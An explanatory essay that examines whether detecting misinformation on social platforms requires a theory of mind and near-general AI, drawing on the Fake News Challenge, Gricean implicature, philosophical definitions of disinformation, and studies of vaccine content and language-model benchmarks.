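# Does detecting misinformation on social platforms require a theory of mind and something approaching general AI?

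## The claim and where it came from

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the poster's purpose. Social platforms carry far more of it than human fact-checkers can read, so engineers have tried to build software to detect it. Since 2017, some AI researchers and philosophers have argued that no program can do this in general unless it can model what people believe and intend, and can reason about any subject a post might raise. On this view, detecting misinformation is about as hard as building a machine with a human range of understanding.

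### The Fake News Challenge

An early version of the claim came from Dean Pomerleau and Delip Rao, technology entrepreneurs who had started out believing the opposite. In 2017 they launched the Fake News Challenge, a contest for software that could filter fabrications out of a stream of news articles. Pomerleau had casually bet friends in machine learning that spam-filtering methods would work. A spam filter is a classifier, a program that assigns an item to a category, usually with a score, after training on examples that people have labeled. Given enough junk and ordinary mail, it learns which words and addresses tend to separate the two. "I came into [the Fake News Challenge] naively," Pomerleau said in The Register's *Roses are red, violets are blue, fake-news-detecting AI is fake news, too*.

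Conversations with journalists and other researchers changed the founders' minds. Anyone can look up the height of the Statue of Liberty, but it is much harder to establish whether an event was an accident, or whether two leaders who appear friendly have secretly fallen out. Some true stories rest on anonymous sources, and officials deny others. Nobody had a clean database of verified facts to train a program on, and Rao thought a working system would need "a very subtle understanding and reasoning of the world." Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, San Diego, had meanwhile criticized the contest's original design, in which each entry would return a one or a zero for every article, plus a confidence score.

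Pomerleau and Rao came to regard fully automatic truth labeling as "virtually impossible" with the AI of the day. They told The Register that a classifier able to distinguish right from wrong would require superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) or artificial general intelligence. Both terms come from the reporter's paraphrase, so it is hard to know how precisely the two men meant them.

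They then changed the contest to stance detection. The program receives a headline and the body of an article, and must decide whether the body agrees with the headline, disagrees with it, discusses the same topic without taking a side, or is about something else. A fact-checker who investigates a claim has to find relevant documents, work out each one's stance on the claim, judge how far to trust it, and reach a verdict. Stance detection covers only the second of these steps and leaves the verdict to a person. Lipton approved of the change, preferring a modest, concrete task to one he called "magical and infeasible."

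Fifty teams took part, and the best entries scored about 0.82 out of 1. Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues (2018) reran the top three systems in *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* and found that this score overstated what they could do. The organizers had created many of the headline–article pairs by random matching, so 72.8 percent were unrelated. Another 17.7 percent were labeled "discuss," 7.4 percent "agree" and 2.0 percent "disagree." An entry earned a quarter of a point for correctly sorting a pair as related or unrelated, and another three quarters if it then put the right label on a related pair. It is easy to tell that a headline about floods in Gaza is unrelated to a story about Apple, and the best systems almost never failed at this sorting. A program that sorted every pair correctly and then labeled every related one "discuss" would have scored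 0.833, beating the winner without detecting any stance.

The "disagree" label matters most for catching a false headline, and the entries did very poorly on it. Hanselowski and colleagues measured performance on each label with the F1 score, which combines precision (P, the share of flagged items that belong in the category) and recall (R, the share of the category that the program finds). F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so a program has to do well on both to score near 1. On "disagree," the winning entry scored 0.035, the runner-up 0.151, and human raters 0.667.

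All three systems relied heavily on shared words. If an article made the headline's point in synonyms, they often labeled the pair "unrelated," and words like "said" or "allegedly" made them more likely to choose "discuss." They could detect disagreement when a writer used a word such as "hoax," but not when the writer remarked that a bizarre story sounded outlandish because it was outlandish. The systems also did not transfer well to other kinds of text. When the researchers trained them on the contest's articles and tested them on reader comments from New York Times debates, their average F1 across the four labels was 0.34 to 0.37, compared with 0.52 to 0.57 for the same designs trained on the comments themselves.

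The task was not easy for people either. Five raters labeled 200 pairs, and when the researchers excluded the unrelated pairs, agreement dropped to 0.218, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Scores on the challenge kept rising. Oxford Analytica's *Algorithms are insufficient to curb disinformation* reports a score of 88 percent for 2019, and more than 90 percent for a system from the company DarwinAI and the University of Waterloo. If those figures use the contest's measure, on which the human raters reached 0.859, software overtook people at this narrow task within a few years. The higher scores did not make the software able to detect misinformation. Oxford Analytica judged that such models could check simple factual statements but not allegations that depend on context, such as "COVID-19 vaccines can be dangerous."

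### Facebook's forecast and the replies

The dispute reached a wider public in 2018 through Facebook. On April 10 the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before two Senate committees, mainly because a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained the data of as many as 87 million users. He mentioned AI about 23 times in five hours, according to The Washington Post's *Mark Zuckerberg believes AI will fix Facebook, but he can’t say how*.

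Zuckerberg's widely remembered forecast of five to ten years was about hate speech, though writers have often attached it to other subjects. Senator John Thune had asked how Facebook told hate speech from legitimate political discourse. According to the U.S. Congress record of the hearing, Zuckerberg replied that hate speech was one of the hardest problems for AI because it is linguistically nuanced and Facebook's users write in so many languages. He contrasted it with terrorist propaganda. Of the ISIS and al-Qaida content that Facebook took down, he said, AI systems had flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. That figure covers only what Facebook removed, so it doesn't measure how much the company missed. He then said he was optimistic that "over a 5- to 10-year period" AI tools would be able to handle "the linguistic nuances of different types of content."

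"Different types of content" could be read to include misinformation, but the forecast with a timeframe was about hate speech. When Senator Dianne Feinstein asked about election interference, Zuckerberg mentioned misinformation, but the AI tools he described were for finding fake accounts that might spread it. A program can detect a fake account without judging whether its posts are true. He made his broadest promise in an exchange with Senator John Cornyn about responsibility for content, saying that AI tools would "over the long term" be the scalable way to root out most harmful material. BuzzFeed News' *Why Facebook Will Never Fully Solve Its Problems With AI* lists fake news among the material he had in mind, but the list is not part of a direct quote.

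Zuckerberg offered AI as a remedy for harmful content in general, with no firm date, but gave a date for hate speech. Reporters almost immediately combined the two claims. The Washington Post reported that AI would resolve Facebook's most pressing crises, including fake news, within five to ten years.

Facebook's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was less hopeful. He is a pioneer of deep learning, the family of methods behind most modern AI. At a conference in Paris that May, he said machine learning had become fairly effective at blocking extremist videos and identifying fake accounts. False news was the hardest problem, and "AI is nowhere near being able to solve that problem," according to Bloomberg's *AI ‘Part of the Answer’ to Fake News, Facebook Scientist Says*.

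LeCun gave two reasons for the verdict. The first was that the same images or words can serve different purposes. A terrorist group and a television news program may show the same footage, and a civil rights group may quote a hateful speech to warn people about it. LeCun added that the systems generally did not understand irony or humor. The second reason was that the systems struggled whenever a correct judgment depended on facts from outside their training data. In an earlier interview, in Xconomy's *As Facebook Fights Fake News, LeCun Sees Bigger Role for A.I*, he had said that giving machines something like common sense might take decades. He had also said that assessing the reliability of news is hard "because who is to say?", a difficulty that engineering cannot remove.

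Academics outside the company tended to be even more pessimistic. Bart Selman, an AI professor at Cornell, told BuzzFeed News that handling hate speech in context would take "fairly sophisticated forms of ethical reasoning and journalistic integrity," and that AI was at least 20 to 30 years from having them. Tarleton Gillespie, who studies platforms at Microsoft Research, thought AI could probably never do what the companies wanted, but his objection had less to do with intelligence. He argued that culture, language and the tactics of rule-breakers keep changing, so the examples a program learns from go out of date, and people will always have to assess new forms of abuse.

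The best-known reply, *No, AI won't solve the fake news problem*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, appeared in the New York Times on October 20, 2018. Marcus and Davis took the five-to-ten-year forecast to be about fake news and called it implausible. They wrote that the AI of the day worked at the level of keywords, looking for statistical links between word patterns, sources and unreliable stories. They granted that this had some value, since for a long time most articles containing "Brad," "Angelina" and "divorce" were untrustworthy tabloid stories, and a report deserves more trust in the Wall Street Journal than in the National Enquirer. But a program that has learned such patterns has not understood the story. They thought that automating the detection of fake news might be possible decades later, after several major advances in AI.

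All these people were judging software older than today's large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions, reason in words and use tools such as web search. Their timetables may well have been too long. Meta, Facebook's parent company, reports in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that it is experimenting with more advanced AI in its enforcement, while people still make the most complex and high-impact decisions.

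A mistaken timetable would not settle whether detecting misinformation requires a theory of mind and something approaching general AI, though. A new system that detects misinformation very well, and can also reason about other minds and nearly any subject, would be consistent with the claim. A counterexample would have to be a program that detects misinformation in general but lacks those abilities.

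### The terms

Writers in 2017 and 2018 mostly used the phrase "fake news," which covered hoaxes, propaganda and slanted reporting. Researchers now usually separate misinformation from disinformation, which is misinformation spread in order to mislead, though some philosophers dispute that definition. A man who advertises a made-up cancer cure to sell pills is spreading disinformation, while a customer who passes the advert on to a sick friend out of kindness is spreading misinformation, even if the two posts have the same text.

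Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, know, want and intend, and to use this to predict their behavior. Psychologists often explain it with a story they tell young children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for her marble? The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and still believes the marble is there. Three-year-olds tend to say the box, where the marble really is. Most children answer correctly from about age four or five, when they can keep track of a belief they know to be false. Researchers have since put many such stories to language models, and disagree about what the models' answers prove.

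The marble story is relevant to misinformation because a misleading post affects what readers believe, and a detector has to track those beliefs separately from the facts. A detector that tracks only the facts cannot predict who will be misled.

General AI, or artificial general intelligence, has many definitions, but here it means a system that can learn and reason about as well as a person across nearly all subjects. Computer scientists informally call a problem AI-complete if fully solving it would require general AI. The label imitates "NP-complete," a term from the mathematics of computation for problems so connected that a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all the others. Mathematicians can prove that a problem is NP-complete, but nobody has a comparable proof for AI-completeness. Calling misinformation detection AI-complete is therefore an opinion about its difficulty,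 and it needs a supporting argument.

### The argument in four premises

No single author has made that argument in full. It is a reconstruction from the work of several, including Pomerleau and Rao, LeCun, and Marcus and Davis, and some of them might reject part of it.

1. Whether a post is misinformation depends on what it leads readers to believe, and sometimes on why someone posted it, not only on the literal truth of its words.
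2. Working out those beliefs and purposes takes a theory of mind.
3. Judging whether the resulting belief is false takes open-ended knowledge and reasoning.
4. No narrower substitute works in the general case.

The claim is that detecting misinformation in the general case requires a theory of mind and something approaching general AI. The general case means any post, on any subject, in any language, including claims that nobody has checked before.

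The sentence about vaccines can illustrate all four premises. "COVID-19 vaccines can be dangerous" is literally true, since a small number of people have had serious reactions. On a hospital's page for patients with a particular allergy, it is sound advice. In a post to worried parents that doesn't mention how rare the reactions are, it may lead them to think the vaccine is a bigger threat than the disease. The words are the same in both places, so the difference must lie in what readers conclude and perhaps in what the writer intended (premise 1). Marcus and Davis's worked example was also an article that misled more by its framing than by outright falsehood.

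To see the difference, a detector has to work out what a worried parent already believes and what that parent will infer when the post doesn't mention rarity (premise 2). It then has to determine whether the inference is wrong by comparing the risks of a vaccine with those of an infection, perhaps by age group. The next post may be about a dam, a tariff or a football transfer, and no list drawn up in advance covers them all (premise 3). LeCun's point about knowledge from outside the training data and Rao's about "subtle understanding" both refer to this problem.

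Premise 4 is meant to rule out a shortcut. A program might reach the right verdict without any of this work because the account has posted false medical claims before, or because the wording resembles many posts that fact-checkers have already rejected. Marcus and Davis's tabloid example is a shortcut of this kind. It works until Brad and Angelina really do divorce. Then the same three words appear in accurate reports, and the learned pattern leads the program to the wrong verdict.

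The two halves of the conclusion are partly independent. The need for a theory of mind rests on premises 1 and 2. Someone who defines misinformation narrowly, as sentences that are literally false, can reject premise 1 and drop most of that need, but still has to find out which sentences are false, which is the task premise 3 describes. A reader who thinks a good enough encyclopedia and search engine could settle nearly all factual questions may doubt premise 3 and still accept that detecting misleading posts requires some understanding of other minds. Both halves need premise 4, because the first three premises only describe how a thoughtful person would do the task, and machines often do things differently from people.

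### What "requires" can mean

Much of the disagreement is over what "detection" means. The claim that detection requires general AI may mean that perfect detection does, with no misses and no false alarms. Even general AI might not meet that standard, since people have general intelligence and still often disagree about what is misleading.

A more interesting reading is that the software must detect misinformation at a human level, doing as well as a careful fact-checker with the same evidence and time. Pomerleau and Rao seem to have had something like this in mind when they gave up on their truth classifier, and the four premises are most persuasive on this reading. But "human-level" is imprecise, since the five raters agreed so little about whether an article supported a headline or merely discussed it, which is a simpler task than judging truth.

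Useful detection requires only that a platform, or the people who work for it, do better with the software than without it. The argument has little force against this standard, because Premise 4 is that narrow methods don't work in the general case, and a platform can get a lot of value from a tool that never attempts the general case. For example, removing a network of fake accounts takes down all their false posts without anyone having to read them. Pomerleau and Rao also settled for a narrower task in 2017, when they replaced judging truth with detecting stance. A stance detection program is useful if it lets a fact-checker find the six articles that dispute a rumor in a minute instead of an hour, even if it can't determine whether the rumor is true.

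## True statements that mislead readers

According to the first half of premise 1, whether a post is misinformation depends on what it leads readers to believe. If that is wrong, a detector can ignore readers and check sentences against the facts one at a time. The information scholar Sille Obelitz Søe gives the most detailed defense of the premise in *Algorithmic detection of misinformation and disinformation* (2018), building on the work of the philosopher of language Paul Grice.

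### How hearers work out what a speaker means

Grice's 1957 essay "Meaning" distinguishes two uses of the verb "mean." Certain spots on the skin mean measles only if the patient actually has measles, and Grice called this natural meaning. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, even if the driver rings them by mistake while seats are still free. Grice called this nonnatural meaning and explained it by the speaker's intentions. The driver intends the passengers to believe that the bus is full, to recognize this intention, and to believe that the bus is full because they recognize it.

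People often mean more than their sentences do. In his 1967 lectures "Logic and Conversation," Grice set out how hearers recover the rest. Conversation usually has some purpose that the speakers share, and each of them assumes that the others' remarks serve it. Grice called this the Cooperative Principle and divided it into four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
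- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Grice phrased these maxims as commands, but he meant them to describe what people ordinarily do and expect. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the hearer uses context to work out what the speaker could have meant that would make it cooperative after all. This meaning, which the speaker conveys without saying it, is called an implicature.

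Grice's best-known example is a letter of reference. A student, Mr. X, has applied for a job in philosophy, and his teacher writes that his English is excellent and his attendance at tutorials has been regular. The letter ends there. Someone on the hiring side can reason as follows:

1. The letter doesn't mention X's philosophy, so it gives much less information than an employer needs.
2. The teacher is not refusing to cooperate, because then there would have been no reason to write at all.
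3. The teacher is not short of knowledge either, since X is his own student, and he knows that the employer wants more than this.
4. He must therefore want to convey something that he is reluctant to put on paper.
5. That makes sense only if he thinks X is no good at philosophy, so this is what he means.

Every step after the first relies on an assumption about what the teacher knows, wants or expects the reader to work out. This is why premise 1 leads to premise 2, that detection requires a theory of mind. The conclusion also depends on the job, since the same two statements would be praise in a reference for a post teaching English.

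### True disinformation

A speaker can exploit this reasoning to deceive. The philosopher Don Fallis argues that some disinformation is entirely true, and a standard example is a story about Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop of Alexandria. He was escaping by boat when his pursuers caught up, failed to recognize him and asked where Athanasius was. "He is not far away," he replied, and they hurried on. They assumed that the man was being helpful and would have said so if he were Athanasius, so they inferred that the bishop was somewhere up ahead. Rambod, Samadi and Eslami (2026) argue in *Disinformation as weaponised ignorance* that the case counts against any definition that requires disinformation to be false.

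A false statement isn't necessarily misleading, either. In *What Is Disinformation?*, Fallis (2015) defines misleading information as information that is likely to create false beliefs, whether or not it deceives anyone on a given occasion. The Onion, a satirical newspaper, once reported that Al Gore had placed his infant son in a rocket to escape a dying planet. Its editors knew the story was false, but they expected readers to know it too. Mapmakers knowingly draw roads far too wide because nobody could see them at true scale. Fallis also describes a lie that fails. To protect a friend from the police, you tell them he is hiding in the cemetery, though you believe he is staying with cousins outside the city. But he has gone to hide in the cemetery without telling you, so your lie sends the police to the right place.

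A program that flagged every literal falsehood would therefore flag the Onion and the mapmaker, and let Athanasius through.

### Søe's argument and its conclusion about machines

Søe extends Fallis's idea to people who mean no harm. A reader who is misled by a true post may share it in good faith, with no intention to mislead, but the post still carries the same false implicature for the next reader. Søe calls this true misinformation. A careless writer can also create it by leaving out a detail that would have kept readers from drawing the wrong conclusion.

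Engineers had mostly not allowed for true statements that mislead. Søe examined four projects for detecting or modeling misinformation and found four different definitions, most based on falsity or inaccuracy. PHEME, a European project for sorting rumors on social media, defined misinformation as something untrue that people spread unwittingly. Kumar and Geethakumari, who proposed an algorithm for Twitter, used a dictionary definition that applies especially to content meant to deceive. The two systems could therefore label the same tweet differently even if both worked perfectly. Søe had also pointed out in an earlier dissertation, *The Urge to Detect, the Need to Clarify* (2016), that "inaccurate" and "false" are not the same, because a true statement can be inaccurate if it doesn't give the full picture.

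Søe's main argument is that the truth of the words and the truth of what readers conclude from them can vary independently:

| | Readers reach a true conclusion | Readers reach a false conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **The words are true** | The reference letter, if Mr. X is bad at philosophy | The same letter, if Mr. X is good at philosophy |
| **The words are false** | Irony and satire that readers recognize | An ordinary lie that readers believe |

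The top row is the hardest for a fact-checking program to handle. Suppose Mr. X is a fine philosopher and his teacher wants to ruin his chances. The letter is then disinformation, even though a check of its claims about his English and attendance would find no errors. Since true statements may or may not be misinformation or disinformation, Søe concludes that the main feature of both is that they mislead. Intention comes second, because it distinguishes misinformation from disinformation, and literal truth comes third.

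Søe argues that when a writer misleads by omission, the only false thing may be the reader's belief. This is a reply to the possible objection that these cases always contain a false implicature, so detection is still about truth and falsity. If the reader's belief counted as part of the content, any statement would become partly false as soon as somebody misunderstood it.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants to check the content alone. But truth is still important, even though Søe ranks it third. Nobody can tell whether the letter misleads without knowing whether Mr. X is any good at philosophy. A detector still has to judge whether a belief is true, and now it is one that nobody has written down. Premise 3, about knowledge and reasoning, is therefore as important as before.

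A post that misleads one person may be harmless to another who knows more, so it also matters whose beliefs count. Søe follows Fallis in asking whether the content is more likely than not to create false beliefs, which a detector could estimate without knowing every reader. But likely effects cannot be the only test. Rambod and colleagues cite studies in which accurate information about the safety of the MMR vaccine left some skeptical parents more convinced that the vaccine causes autism. A detector that judged posts only by what those parents came to believe would flag accurate information from a health authority.

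Rambod and colleagues direct this objection at the philosopher Mona Simion, who defines disinformation by its effect on knowledge. She counts content r as disinformation if taking it in lowers an audience's probability for some true proposition p, or Pr(p | r) < Pr(p). They would also require the content to have the function of misleading, which brings in the poster's purpose. A simpler remedy may work for misinformation. By their own report, the probability in Simion's definition is the one the evidence warrants, which can differ from how confident a parent feels. Accurate safety data do not make it less reasonable to think a vaccine safe. A detector could likewise estimate what a sensible reader would infer from what a post includes and leaves out, and disregard perverse reactions, though it would still need a model of that reader.

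Søe argued that to detect a misleading statement, a program would have to derive the statement's implicature, notice that it differs from the literal meaning and recognize that it is misleading in the context. For omissions, the program would have to know what the writer had left out. Søe called detecting misleadingness difficult, "if not impossible," and concluded that programs probably could not detect misinformation automatically.

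This conclusion has much less support than the analysis before it. It relies on Blair's 1992 work on information retrieval and Goffey's 2008 work on algorithms, and Søe describes detection software as a set of if-then rules. Large language models do not work from such rules. They learn from vast amounts of text in which writers constantly imply things. Grice's theory does not rule out that the models learn to follow these implications, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

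### The Boy Scouts and the condom policy

Marcus and Davis made much the same point as Søe in their 2018 article, using a real news story. That May, the conservative website WorldNetDaily (WND) published an "exclusive" headlined "Condoms required at Scouts' 24th World Jamboree," as the Atlanta television station 11Alive reported in its *VERIFY* segment. In the key passage, which the fact-checking site Snopes quotes, the writer first says that the Boy Scouts have decided to accept gay and lesbian people and that girls are now welcome too. The writer then asks, "So what's next?" and answers that it is a mandate to make condoms available to all participants at "its global gathering."

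Most of the passage is true. The Boy Scouts of America lifted its ban on openly gay members in 2014, accepted openly gay adult leaders in 2015 and announced in October 2017 that it would admit girls, according to Snopes. The rules for the World Scout Jamboree also require the host to make condoms easily accessible to all participants. But the passage wrongly suggests that the membership changes led to the condom rule. Condoms had been available at jamborees since the early 1990s, and the policy came from the World Organization of the Scout Movement, an international body that oversees the event.

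Marcus and Davis pointed out that the usual shortcuts fail here. No telltale phrase gives the story away, since "Boy Scouts" and "gay" have appeared together in plenty of accurate reports, and WND publishes legitimate news along with conspiracy theories. To catch the error by reading, a detector has to make a series of inferences:

1. "So what's next?" is not a request for information. It presents the condom mandate as a further step in the changes the writer has just listed.
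2. "Its" refers to the Boy Scouts of America, so readers will take the gathering, and probably the mandate, to be that organization's own.
3. Readers will therefore conclude that the policy is new and that admitting gay members and girls brought it about.
4. The passage gives no date for the policy. If the policy is older than the changes in membership, the conclusion is false, so the detector has to find out when it began.
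5. The policy dates from about 1992, and the changes in membership from 2014 to 2017. A cause cannot come after its effect.
6. The false conclusion is the point of the passage and not an incidental detail, so the passage as a whole misleads.

The fifth step is harder than it looks because the guidelines that Snopes quotes for the 2019 jamboree date from March 2016, two years after the Boy Scouts of America lifted its ban on gay members. A program that stopped there could rule out the 2017 decision to admit girls as the cause, but the admission of gay members would still fit WND's story. The program has to keep searching in case the 2016 text repeats an older rule. According to a page of the World Organization of the Scout Movement's *World Scouting Report*, which Snopes dates to 2006, the organization's policy "for nearly 15 years" had been to give free condoms to participants who asked for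 them at the jamboree's health centers.

Background knowledge can lead readers to doubt the implied story even before they find the date. The passage suggests that mixing boys and girls created a need for condoms. But Snopes notes that girls had long belonged to Scout groups in most countries, and organizers expected about half of the participants in 2019 to be girls.

The example is imperfect because "its global gathering" is inaccurate if "its" means the Boy Scouts of America, which co-hosted the jamboree with the Canadian and Mexican associations. A very careful sentence-by-sentence checker could have objected to "its", but the correction would have been about who organizes the jamboree and would have left the false cause in place.

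It isn't obvious which claim to check. 11Alive asked whether condoms would be distributed at the Boy Scout jamboree and answered "No, not exactly," because they would be available only at the medical facilities. Snopes asked whether the Boy Scouts had introduced a new policy shortly after opening membership to girls. Snopes's question was more useful because it made WND's implication explicit.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

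Showing that misleading truths are a serious problem for a platform takes more than a single article about Scouts. The best evidence on this comes from *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, a 2024 paper in Science by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand. They asked how much stories on Facebook had reduced Americans' willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine when it became available in early 2021, and how much of that effect came from stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation.

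The harm a story does depends on how persuasive it is and how many people see it. To measure persuasion, the researchers ran experiments in which they showed vaccine headlines to 18,725 people and asked about their intention to get vaccinated. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that had circulated on Facebook, and combined these predictions with data on how often the platform's roughly 233 million American users had seen each link.

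Flagged misinformation did more damage per view but received only 8.7 million views, or 0.3 percent of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. One unflagged Chicago Tribune story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, reached nearly 55 million people. Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that flagged posts lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged but skeptical content lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

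Those figures are predictions about intentions, and some people who said they were less willing may have gone to the clinic anyway. The study also measured persuasion, not false belief. The doctor really had died, and the authorities really were investigating. A reader who took the story as proof that the vaccine had killed him went beyond the evidence, while one who concluded that officials were looking into a possible rare reaction understood it correctly. Both might have become warier of the vaccine. So the factor of 46 does not measure how much more people are misled by true stories than by false ones. It does show that the flagged falsehoods were a very small part of what discouraged people from vaccination, and that anyone looking for misleading content in the rest will have to look among accurate reports.

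### How well models detect misleading implication

Researchers were training models to predict readers' reactions before ChatGPT appeared. Saadia Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Misinfo Reaction Frames*, collected people's responses to more than 25,000 headlines about COVID-19, climate change and cancer. People described what they thought the writer wanted to convey, how the headline made them feel, and what they might do about it. Models trained on these responses could predict common reactions to new headlines. In a user study, showing people the machine-written implications next to the headlines increased their trust in real news and reduced their trust in misinformation.

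That covers roughly the third inference in the Boy Scouts example, where the detector predicts what readers will conclude. The later inferences are still harder for newer models. *RCMN* (2026), a benchmark of misleading messages in influential public discourse, gave models a claim and some context but withheld the fuller evidence behind the reference answers. Models from several families could often infer how readers were likely to interpret a message, how strongly it would stir their emotions and what the communicator was trying to do. They were considerably less reliable at identifying how the message misled, particularly when it left something out or took material out of context.

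This weakness is less significant than it may seem, because the year 1992 can't be inferred from the WND passage, and a person with only the passage couldn't supply it either. The *RCMN* result suggests that guessing the reader's interpretation and finding the missing fact are separate abilities, and that current models need much less help with the first. The second depends largely on retrieving evidence, which falls under premise 3.

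True statements can also mislead models. *MisleadQA* (2026) took questions that each of six models could answer correctly unaided and added a passage that was true but did not apply to the question. In 29 percent of cases on average, the models switched to the wrong answer that the passage suggested. They still answered correctly in 57 percent of cases and mostly declined to answer in the rest. When the passage was false but did apply to the question, the rate of wrong answers rose to 75 percent.

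The models were misled on an average of 29 percent of items, but they differed widely. OLMo-2-13B, a small open model far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, was misled on 73 percent, while the other five ranged from 16 to 26 percent. Recognizing that a passage does not apply to a question evidently does not always stop a model from using it. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models whether each passage applied to its question. On items where OLMo-2-13B had judged that the passage did not apply, it still gave the suggested wrong answer 62 percent of the time, compared with 7 to 19 percent for the others.

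A model that is misled by true statements may still be useful as a detector, because human readers may make the same mistake. But it has to keep that mistake separate from its own estimate of what is true, as children do in the Sally-Anne test when they say that Sally will look for her marble in the basket, even though they know it has been moved.

Models may also treat factual accuracy as a sign of honesty. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested them on texts, some by writers who argued for things they did not believe. The models often judged deceptive texts truthful, citing the accuracy of the claims. They sometimes judged incorrect statements truthful too, if these were plausible or the writer sounded confident. Deception in this study depends on what the writer believes, so a deceptive text need not mislead anyone about the world. Still, a program that treats accuracy as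 a sign of honesty would probably accept the reference letter and the WND passage, where the accurate details make the false conclusion believable.

None of these experiments supports Søe's suggestion that software cannot handle meaning beyond the literal at all. Models recover a good deal of it.

### Checking only literal falsehoods

A platform could avoid most of these difficulties by acting only against claims that are literally false. Users would then have a specific claim to contest on appeal, whereas they can fairly complain if a company penalizes them for conclusions that others drew. The rule would also protect accurate but unwelcome reporting, such as the Tribune's story about the doctor.

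It would also do some good. *AI and Fake News* (2018), a reply to Marcus and Davis, accuses them of the nirvana fallacy, rejecting a useful measure because it isn't perfect. A lot of what had spread on Facebook was blatant fabrication, and keeping it from spreading quickly and earning money would help a lot even if subtler deceptions got through. This is a sound argument that imperfect detection is useful, but it doesn't show that a program limited to literal falsehoods detects misinformation in general, because such a program would miss everything in the top right of Søe's table.

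The vaccine study gives an idea of how much that might be. Flagged and unflagged skeptical content together lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.33 points, and the flagged posts accounted for about 2 percent of this. Much of the rest was legitimate news that no platform should suppress, but a literal-falsehood rule cannot separate it from the misleading part. Propagandists can also learn from such a rule how to comply with it, by selecting true stories and letting readers draw the false conclusion.

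The narrow rule still requires interpretation. A program that checks literal claims has to recognize that Onion articles are jokes, and it has to work out what "its" refers to before it can determine whether a sentence about "its global gathering" is true.

Fact-checkers judge what a story implies as well as what it literally claims. Snopes rated the Boy Scouts story "Mostly False," a label it uses for claims whose primary elements are demonstrably false, although some ancillary details may be accurate. Most sentences in WND's passage were accurate, but Snopes treated the implied story of a new policy as the primary element and the true statements as the details. A platform that acts on such ratings is already judging what posts imply, even if its written rules mention only false claims.

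## Whether a detector must know what the poster intended

The other half of premise 1 is that whether a post is misinformation sometimes depends on why someone posted it. Taken literally, this conflicts with the usual definition, which counts false or misleading content as misinformation whatever the poster's purpose. Purpose matters when deciding whether a post is disinformation and what a platform can fairly do about it. A detector may therefore need to work out posters' motives for those decisions, but not to identify misinformation.

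### Definitions by intention and by harm

The philosophers Lange and Lechterman (2021), in *Combating disinformation with AI*, hold definitions of disinformation to two standards. A definition should be accurate, separating disinformation from parody, satire and honest error as a thoughtful person would. It should also be practical, so that observers can apply it with the evidence they have and at a tolerable cost. They compare three candidates:

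- **Intention:** misleading information that someone intends to cause harm.
- **Harm:** misleading information that causes or risks systematic harm to someone for the benefit of someone else.
- **Hybrid:** misleading information that either meets the intention test or systematically harms or risks harming someone.

"Misleading" here means likely to cause false beliefs, so all three definitions allow for true disinformation.

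The intention definition covers plots that fail, such as a forged health warning that nobody believes. But observers often don't know who started a rumor, and even when they do, they can learn little about what that person intended. During a pandemic, some people invent or repeat claims about treatments without malice, while others hide their motives. The definition also requires an intention to harm, which is different from an intention to mislead. According to PoliticsHome, the Macedonian teenagers behind many of the fake news sites of 2016 did not care who won the American election. They wanted advertising money, and they got many clicks from angry Americans.

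The harm definition fits the teenagers better, because they profited at their readers' expense, and it does not require anyone to prove a motive. It does not easily cover the failed plot, although the word "risks" may include some cases. Harm is also hard to predict, and its size is often clear only afterward.

Lange and Lechterman consider the hybrid definition the most accurate, but also the hardest to apply because it requires measuring harm and intention separately. They recommend choosing a definition to suit the response. The harm definition is enough for a campaign that only corrects the public record. A campaign that punishes people has to distinguish the guilty from the innocent, which generally requires knowing their intentions.

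### Disinformation without lies or false beliefs

Mona Simion's definition depends on how content affects its audience's knowledge, so the content doesn't have to be false or intended to mislead. In one of Simion's examples, a trusted village journalist who is too easily impressed by scientific disagreement reports on local television that scientists disagree about climate change and the safety of vaccines. The report is true, since a few do dissent, and the journalist doesn't want to mislead anyone, but the villagers now hesitate to believe what nearly all the experts think. In another example, an AI system learns to spread false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, although its makers never intended this.

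Harris (2023), in *Beyond Belief*, replies that it is unclear why the AI's output should count as disinformation rather than simply as misinformation or fake news. Harris concedes that the disagreement may come down to intuition. The disagreement makes little difference to a detector meant to find false vaccine claims, because both philosophers would want it to find them. It would matter if a platform's rules set a penalty specifically for content labeled "disinformation."

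Simion's definition also covers some innocent remarks. Suppose a friend truthfully tells you that it is raining. You know that Mary dislikes rain, so you become less confident that she is out for a walk. She is in fact out walking, so the remark has made you less confident of something true. Simion accepts that this is strictly disinformation, but explains that it would be out of place to complain, because nobody was discussing Mary's walk. A program that applied the definition mechanically would flag harmless remarks like this one. To apply it sensibly, the program could ignore the poster's motives, but it would have to understand readers well enough to know what they were trying to find out.

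Harris keeps the requirement of intention but denies that the aim must be to create a false belief. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 came down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, the Kremlin and media outlets close to it spread several incompatible stories. In one, Ukrainian fighter jets had attacked the plane on American instructions. In another, NATO had been trying to hit Vladimir Putin's private jet. Spreading both would have been a foolish way to make the public believe either. Harris thinks the aim was to confuse people so that they would stop trusting any account. He compares it to the scene in the film *Spartacus* where one slave after another claims to be Spartacus. The later ones can hardly expect the Romans to believe them, but they keep the Romans from learning who the real Spartacus is.

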